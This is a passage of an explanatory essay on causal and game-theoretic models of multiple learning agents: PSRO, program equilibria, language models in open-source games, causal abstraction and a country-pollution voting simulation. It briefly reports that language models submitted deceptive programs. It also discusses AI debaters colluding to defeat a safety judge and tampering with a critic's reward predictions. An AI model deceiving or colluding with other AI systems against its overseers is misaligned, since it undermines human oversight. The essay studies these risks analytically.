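If the steps are 0.25 instead of 0.05, the exponent is 2 and the chance is about 16%. Ånestrand ignores the small chance of a bad outcome to keep his example simple. In a mechanised SCM, $\tilde{M}$ has no noise, so a function has to return one of the two outcomes. A relation can include both outcomes but not their probabilities.

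The learner may also influence which situations it learns from. Ånestrand describes a system with two situations, in which the learner's action affects which one comes next. For some parameters, the best action in each situation makes that situation recur. A learner that masters one situation first then never encounters the other again, so it never finishes learning how to act there. The policy and the frequency of each situation depend on each other, so his graph has arrows in both directions between them.

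### Learners that don't settle down

All these models assume that learning converges. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that several agents learning at the same time can instead cycle through policies, which their model doesn't capture.

Matching pennies is a simple case. Suppose each player gains 1 by winning and loses 1 by losing, and both adjust their probability of heads simultaneously by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$. Unless they start at the equilibrium, where both play heads half the time, their probabilities circle around it, because the first player moves towards matching the second while the second moves away from matching the first. Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + 16\eta^2}$, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the distance grows by about 2% per step until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

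The mechanised SCM has one rational outcome here, but the learners move away from it. If an experimenter measured their policies at one moment, the result would depend mainly on when the experimenter stopped training.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers players who take turns improving their response to each other. If they always find exact best responses and their policies converge, the result is an equilibrium, but if their improvements are only approximate, they may settle on policies that are not.

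### Whole networks as strategies

For large networks, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest building the causal model around a meta-game in which each strategy is a complete trained network. Each agent makes one decision, which network to use, and researchers estimate the payoffs by having the networks play each other many times. This approach is called empirical game-theoretic analysis.

A meta-game avoids several of the earlier problems. If the only available mice have weights $-6$, 0 and 6, one of them is best, although no weight is best in the full range. More generally, a game with finitely many networks always has an equilibrium if agents can randomise between them. Two networks with the same behaviour have the same payoffs. The number of decisions a network makes doesn't matter, because the agent chooses the whole network at once.

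Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the usual way to decide which networks to include. It starts with a few policies, solves the meta-game, trains a new policy against the solution, adds it and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose we start with a player who always chooses rock. The best response is paper, so we add it. With only rock and paper, both players choose paper, so we add scissors, the best response to paper. With all three, the solution is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can do better against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that PSRO converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full game if it solves every meta-game and finds every best response exactly. With large networks, both steps are usually approximate.

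If we stop early, the result may be wrong about the full game. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) says that the quality of the approximation depends entirely on the policies in the list, and measures it by how much an opponent could gain against the best mixture of them. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1, an opponent can gain 1 per round against rock alone. The best mixture of rock and paper plays rock one third of the time and limits the gain to $\tfrac{1}{3}$, while the best mixture of all three limits it to 0.

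The number of combinations to simulate can also become large. With 10 networks each, two players have 100 combinations and five players have 100,000. Since a meta-game treats a network as a single choice, it also doesn't show which of the network's decisions depend on which parts of the environment. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes versions that keep some of this structure by estimating a game tree instead of a single table of payoffs.

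### Agents that read each other's parameters

So far, a policy has affected other agents' actions only through what they observe in the game or what they learned about the policy beforehand. Software agents may also be able to read each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input before choosing an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium, a concept from Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), as a pair of programs that form a Nash equilibrium of this game.

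Suppose both prisoners submit the program "stay silent if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise confess". Both stay silent and serve one year. A prisoner who switches to a different program serves at least five years, because the other then confesses. Neither gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Each program is an ordinary best response to the other, but a prisoner who takes the other's program as fixed can still change the other's action by changing their own program.

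In a mechanised graph, this would require an arrow from one agent's mechanism to another agent's action, $\tilde{D}_2 \to D_1$, but Kenton and colleagues allow only one mechanism among the direct causes of each object-level variable. As with the absent-minded driver, we can solve this by modelling the policy as an event. The people who submit the programs become the agents, their choices of program become the decisions, and both programs have arrows to both actions.

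Neural networks are harder to read than programs. The test for identical code fails if somebody reorders one network's hidden units, even though this doesn't change its behaviour. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* adds that if two networks took each other's weights as input, at least one would need at least as many inputs as it has weights, whereas successful networks usually have far more weights than inputs. Program games also tend to have many equilibria, including one in which both programs always confess.

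Its alternative is to give each agent a single number that measures how different the two policies are. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other 0. Each player submits a threshold $\theta$ and cooperates if the difference they observe is at most $\theta$. Player $i$ observes

$$|\theta_1 - \theta_2| + Z_i$$

where each $Z_i$ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If the first player lowers theirs to $1 - x$, for a small $x$, the first player defects with probability $2x$, but the second now defects with probability $x$. Defecting gains the first player 1 each time and the second player's defections cost 3 each, so the first player's payoff is

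$$3 - 3x + 2x = 3 - x$$

Neither agent gains by lowering or raising its threshold, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, as is any pair of thresholds at or below 0, where both agents always defect.

Which of these equilibria the networks reach depends on their training and, again, on their starting weights. In experiments with a more complicated game, networks that started with random weights usually learned to defect. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random policies reached partly cooperative equilibria.

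Language models offer another way around the difficulty of reading weights, because they can write short programs and read each other's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs instead of actions, and cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive programs all emerged. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's policy, so a policy can respond to what the opponent's code does without requiring an exact match.

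In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) define an equilibrium for agents that are similar but not identical. An agent who considers changing its strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability $b$ and will otherwise keep its current strategy. At $b = 0$ this is a Nash equilibrium, and at $b = 1$ the agents reason as exact copies. With the twins' prison sentences, silence is an equilibrium if $b$ is at least $\tfrac{1}{5}$ and confession is one if $b$ is at most $\tfrac{5}{9}$, so both are equilibria when $b$ is between these values.

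Before a prisoner's dilemma, they also told nine language models how similar the other player was, as a percentage. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine almost always defected. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of cases, and then less at higher scores until it never cooperated.

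Some models responded even to scores that were random noise. Such a score carries no information about what the other player would do, so a model that cooperates because of it can lose to a model that ignores it.

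## When several agents can be modelled as one

The firm in the pricing example was a single agent, although real firms consist of many people who may want different things. Modelling a firm as one agent is reasonable if the model gives the right predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues use this criterion, counting a group as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal.

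Many philosophers require more of a group agent than the behavioural criterion does, such as shared intentions or members who think about each other's minds. The behavioural criterion does not depend on what happens inside the members, so it can apply to a school of fish or a network of AI systems. Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems, since several simple ones might together form an agent with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone.

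### Models at two levels of detail

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives an example of a simplified causal model that failed. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but their experiments gave conflicting results about whether raising it was harmful. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that adds 10 units of LDL and a diet that adds 10 units of HDL both raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart. A model that contains only the total therefore can't predict what happens when the total rises by 10.

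To exclude such cases, Rubenstein and colleagues require the two models to agree about interventions. Let $\tau$ translate detailed outcomes into coarse ones, and let $\omega$ translate detailed interventions into coarse ones. We can intervene in the detailed model and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. Both routes must give the same distribution for every allowed intervention $i$:

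$$\tau\big(\Pr{}_{\text{low}}^{do(i)}\big) = \Pr{}_{\text{high}}^{do(\omega(i))}$$

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model that records only each group's total vote and the winner can correctly predict the effect of running an advertisement. But it has no intervention that corresponds to forcing voter 3 to vote yes, because fixing one vote doesn't determine the group's total.

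Beckers and Halpern also warn that a freely chosen $\omega$ can hide important differences between models. Suppose that in one model a switch controls a lamp, and in another the two are unconnected. If the only interventions allowed in the second model set the switch and the lamp to the same position, we can translate "turn on the switch" as "turn on both". Each model then passes the test for being an abstraction of the other. They prevent this by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$.

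### Mechanised abstraction

Jørgensen and colleagues extend the test to models with mechanism variables. They first align the two models by assigning a set of low-level variables to each high-level variable. These sets cannot be empty or overlap, but they may leave some low-level variables out. The map $\tau$ translates the values of each set into a value of the high-level variable, and $\omega$ translates settings of the corresponding mechanisms. The high-level model is a mechanised abstraction of the low-level one if

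$$\Pr{}_{S(\tilde{M};\,\tilde{y})}\big(\tau(\mathbf{V})\big) = \Pr{}_{S(\tilde{M}^*;\,\omega(\tilde{y}))}\big(\mathbf{V}^*\big)$$

for every mechanism intervention $\tilde{y}$ that $\omega$ can translate, including no intervention at all. The stars mark the high-level model, and $S(\tilde{M};\tilde{y})$ is the set of solutions after the intervention. Each solution gives one distribution, so the equation compares two sets of distributions. If the low-level agents have two equilibria with different high-level outcomes, the high-level model must have both.

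The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every setting of every high-level mechanism is the translation of some low-level setting. Otherwise, the high-level model could contain interventions that nobody can carry out.

Jørgensen and colleagues require only that $\omega$ respect the alignment, rather than deriving it from $\tau$ as Beckers and Halpern do. They leave any further restrictions to the particular application.

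### An actor and a critic

Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In Kenton and colleagues' one-step version, the action $A$ affects a state $S$, which affects the reward $R$. The critic supplies a list $Q$ with one prediction for each action. The actor's utility is the prediction for the action it takes, $Y = Q(A)$, rather than the reward itself. The critic's utility is $-(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when the prediction is accurate.

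Suppose there are two actions and two states, each numbered 0 and 1. State 1 follows action 0 with probability 0.3 and action 1 with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1, and otherwise 0. The critic's best predictions are the average rewards:

$$\text{action 0: } 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41$$

$$\text{action 1: } 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.76$$

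The actor therefore takes action 1. The high-level model contains only an action, a state and a reward, and its single agent maximises the reward. This agent compares the same two averages and also takes action 1. If somebody swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's predictions swap too, and both the actor and the single agent switch to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all state and reward probabilities, and that the abstraction is strong.

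This result explains why a graphical test designed for single agents detects no incentive for either the actor or the critic to influence the state, although the system as a whole clearly steers it. The actor's payoff doesn't depend on the state once the critic's predictions are fixed, and the critic's predictions don't affect the state. Kenton and colleagues had already drawn the smaller graph, where the incentive is visible, but had not justified the simplification.

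The guarantee doesn't cover tampering with the critic, because the alignment leaves the critic out and the high-level model has no corresponding intervention. If somebody fixes the critic's predictions at 0.9 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1, the actor takes action 0 and the average reward falls to 0.41. The high-level model can only represent this as a change to the agent's policy.

The proof also assumes that the critic predicts the reward correctly for both actions. A best-responding critic only has to predict correctly for the action taken, because its utility depends only on that prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.41 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, and the actor always takes action 0. The actor and critic are then best responding to each other, but they do not maximise reward. Jørgensen and colleagues' choice of function for the critic excludes this equilibrium. In practice,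 if the actor occasionally tries the other action, the critic's utility depends on both predictions.

### Two agents with the same goal

Sharing a utility is not enough to make two agents one. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive the same payoff:

| | Second agent: 0 | Second agent: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **First agent: 1** | 0 | 2 |

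If both agents play best responses, there are two equilibria, (0, 0) and (1, 1), since neither agent can gain by deviating from (0, 0) on its own. A single agent that chose both actions would always pick (1, 1). The low-level model has two solutions and the high-level model has only one, so the abstraction fails.

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. *Team Reasoning* points out that it has a third equilibrium if the players can randomise, in which each chooses the better option with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Their average payoff is then only $\tfrac{2}{3}$. More generally, *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) notes that if all members of a team have the same objective, every outcome that is best for the team is a Nash equilibrium, but some equilibria may not be best.

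The two definitions of agency give different results here. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would assign both choices to one agent, as it does for the robot and the human who share a utility. The abstraction test requires the pair to behave like one agent, in addition to sharing a utility.

### First-mover rationality

The pair passes the test if its members instead reason by what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, in which an agent chooses a policy on the assumption that the others will adapt to it. The agent needs a belief model, which lists the other agents and their utilities. It finds the outcome it prefers among all those in which the other agents play best responses, then plays its own part in that outcome.

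In the Hi-Lo game, the first agent reasons that its choice would lead the second to choose the same number, for a payoff of 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1, so it chooses 1. The second agent reasons the same way, so the only solution is (1, 1), as it would be for a single agent.

Both agents reason like the leader in a commitment game, although neither moves first. If their utilities differ, this can lead to a poor outcome for both. In Battle of the Sexes, the first player would go to the opera and the second to the football, each expecting the other to follow, and both would get nothing.

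Even agents that share a utility may fail to act as a single agent would when the best outcomes tie. If (0, 0) also had utility 2, each agent could reasonably choose either action, and they might end up at (0, 1) with utility 0, which a single agent would never choose. First-mover rationality therefore restores the match with a single agent only if there is one best outcome or the agents break ties compatibly.

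First movers can also respond badly when an intervention affects only one of them. If the first agent is forced to choose 0, the second still chooses 1, because its choice depends on what it believes the first would do rather than on the first agent's actual policy. The payoff is 0, whereas a best response would have earned 1. The high-level model does not show this weakness because it only allows both actions to be set together.

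Team reasoning is another way to reach (1, 1). According to *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, players ask "What do we want?" instead of "What do I want?", look for a uniquely best outcome for the group, and play their parts in it. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* cites experimental evidence that people reason this way, but objects that the theory replaces individual payoffs with collective ones and so abandons the principle that players choose what is best for themselves. The objection is weak in Hi-Lo, where both kinds of payoff rank the outcomes identically. First-mover rationality keeps individual payoffs but requires each agent to assume, falsely, that the other will respond to it.

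### Parts that never adapt

It would be useful to know in advance that a group cannot form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind, their Proposition 16. Suppose the high-level model is a strong mechanised abstraction, and consider one of its variables, $S^*$. The proposition has two further conditions:

1. The map $\tau$ never merges different low-level values of the parents of $S^*$ into one high-level value.
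2. The low-level variables that make up $S^*$ all have independent mechanisms, so none of them adapts to anything.

The mechanism of $S^*$ is then not a non-trivial agent, that is, one whose behaviour varies with its circumstances.

The proof starts from any two settings of the other high-level mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting has a low-level intervention that produces it. The parts of $S^*$ don't adapt, so they respond to their parents in the same way after both interventions. The first condition ensures that the high-level parents carry the same information as the low-level ones. Since interventions have matching effects in the two models, $S^*$ must also respond to its parents in the same way in both settings.

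A thermostat shows why the first condition matters. Suppose it turns on the heating below 15 degrees, but the high-level model records only whether the room is "cold", meaning below 20. If 20% of cold readings are below 15 in autumn and 90% are in winter, the thermostat seems to respond more strongly to cold in winter, even though its rule is the same all year.

The proposition also needs a condition that Jørgensen and colleagues don't state. Suppose a commander chooses the best order for the circumstances and a messenger always passes it on unchanged. The high-level model includes the messenger's message and the resulting payoff, but not the commander. The messenger's mechanism is independent, and the message has no parents in the high-level model, so both conditions hold. But the message changes with the circumstances exactly as a rational agent's would, so the high-level messenger is a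 non-trivial agent.

The proof fails here because an omitted variable adapts. It works if the parents of $S^*$ represent every outside variable that directly influences its parts, and no variable that the parts influence. With this condition, the proposition confirms that a whole can adapt only if at least one of its parts does.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results could help with AI debate, a safety proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can see the flaws in each side's case. The debaters must not collude, and the proposition offers limited reassurance that they won't, because networks that have finished training satisfy the second condition even if they learned to collude during training.

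### Countries that vote on pollution

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also measure how closely a group matches one, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If country $c$ pollutes $q_c$ and the world total is $Q$, citizen $i$ has utility

$$a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2$$

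Each citizen benefits from some domestic pollution but is harmed by total world pollution. Each citizen's $a_{ci}$ starts between 0.35 and 0.65, and interventions such as taxes or advocacy lower it by up to 0.1.

The low-level model finds an equilibrium among all the citizens. The high-level model treats each country as an agent whose utility has the same form, with its own coefficients $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_c$ to zero gives the country's best response:

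$$q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_c - \delta_c Q, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{A_c}{B_c}, \quad \delta_c = \frac{D_c}{B_c}$$

Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the interventions change $\alpha_c$ but not $\delta_c$. For two of the three voting systems, they estimate $\delta_c$ by changing preferences only in the other countries and observing how country $c$ responds to the world total. They then train a neural network as $\omega$, to translate the changes in all the citizens' preferences into a value of $\alpha_c$ for each country. They use 1,000 interventions for training and 500 others for testing.

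They compare three voting systems. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) system, citizens report their preferences, payments encourage honesty, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it adopts the median of the citizens' choices. Under random dictatorship, a randomly drawn citizen decides. The errors below are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels without any intervention. For random dictatorship, it averages these levels over the possible dictators.

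| Voting system | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **VCG** | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| **Median** | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| **Random dictator** | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The VCG result serves as a check on the method. A sum of citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility, so the country can be modelled exactly as one agent, and the remaining error comes from training the network. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its low error is more informative. It shows that taxes and advocacy change the median vote in a way the network can learn.

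Under random dictatorship, the model does 9.3% worse than the baseline. The outcome depends mostly on which citizen is drawn as dictator. In the largest country, which has 412 citizens, a citizen's ratio $a_{ci}/b_{ci}$ can be from about 11 to 38 before any intervention, and the interventions change it by much less than the width of that range. No function of the interventions alone could predict the draw. The model would also fail a comparison of whole distributions, which the definition of abstraction requires, because a country with one fixed utility of this form always has a single best level of pollution, whereas a country with a random dictator has many possible levels.

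Low error is weaker evidence of agency than it may seem. Given any pollution levels and any $\delta_c$, the best-response equation holds exactly if

$$\alpha_c = 2\,(q_c + \delta_c Q)$$

The network can therefore fit any outcome that is predictable from the interventions, whether or not the country is pursuing a goal. A network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might be just as accurate.

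Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a similar problem when researchers use causal abstraction to interpret neural networks. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. When they replaced parts of a model's internal state, its output changed as the algorithm predicted in 100% of cases. This match came from the map, since the model had learned nothing.

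A stricter version of the voting test would let each country's $\alpha_c$ depend only on its own citizens' preferences. The model would then have to use a country's goal and the world total to predict how it reacts to changes abroad, and the network could no longer correct a wrong prediction by adjusting $\alpha_c$. Another test would be to fix one country's pollution and check whether the others respond as predicted. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such models could answer these kinds of questions, but their reported tests change only citizens' preferences.

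The design is also simple in ways that favour the model. Citizens' utilities all have the form that the model assumes for countries, the population stays the same, and the test interventions come from the same distribution as the training ones. The baseline ignores the interventions. Under VCG, a linear formula based on each country's average change in preferences would predict pollution exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say that they put simplicity ahead of realism. The simulation shows that their method can distinguish voting systems whose results a country model can reproduce from one whose results it cannot, but it provides no evidence about whether real countries behave like agents.
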